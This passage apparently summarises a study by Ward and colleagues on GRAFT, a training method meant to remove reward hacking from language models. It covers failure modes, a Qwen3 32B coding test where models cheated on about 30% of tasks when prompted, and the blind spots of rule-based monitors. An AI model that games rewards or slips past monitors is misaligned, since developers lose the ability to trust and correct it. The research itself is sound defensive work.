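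The method can fail in several ways. If the policy starts to cheat in every attempt, it produces no honest successes to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the forget set and be lost. Without anchor tasks, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two of the six toy environments, though it hardly changed in the arithmetic task. If detected and undetected hacks have little in common, removing the detected ones may leave the others in place.

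The largest test trained Qwen3 32B on recorded coding sessions, so the model imitated fixed examples instead of adapting to a reward. Half the sessions contained hacking, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the GRAFT version never did, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods had hacking rates below about 5%, and one of the simpler alternatives solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. The test covered 99 tasks, with one training run per method.

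Ward and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and on tasks with a single response. Their monitors followed simple rules with known blind spots, whereas developers increasingly use language models as monitors. They also chose environments in which penalties fail, so their experiments don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Penalties sometimes taught the intended task better. A developer with several monitors could use some to set penalties and others only to route updates, which would keep the second group out of the reward.
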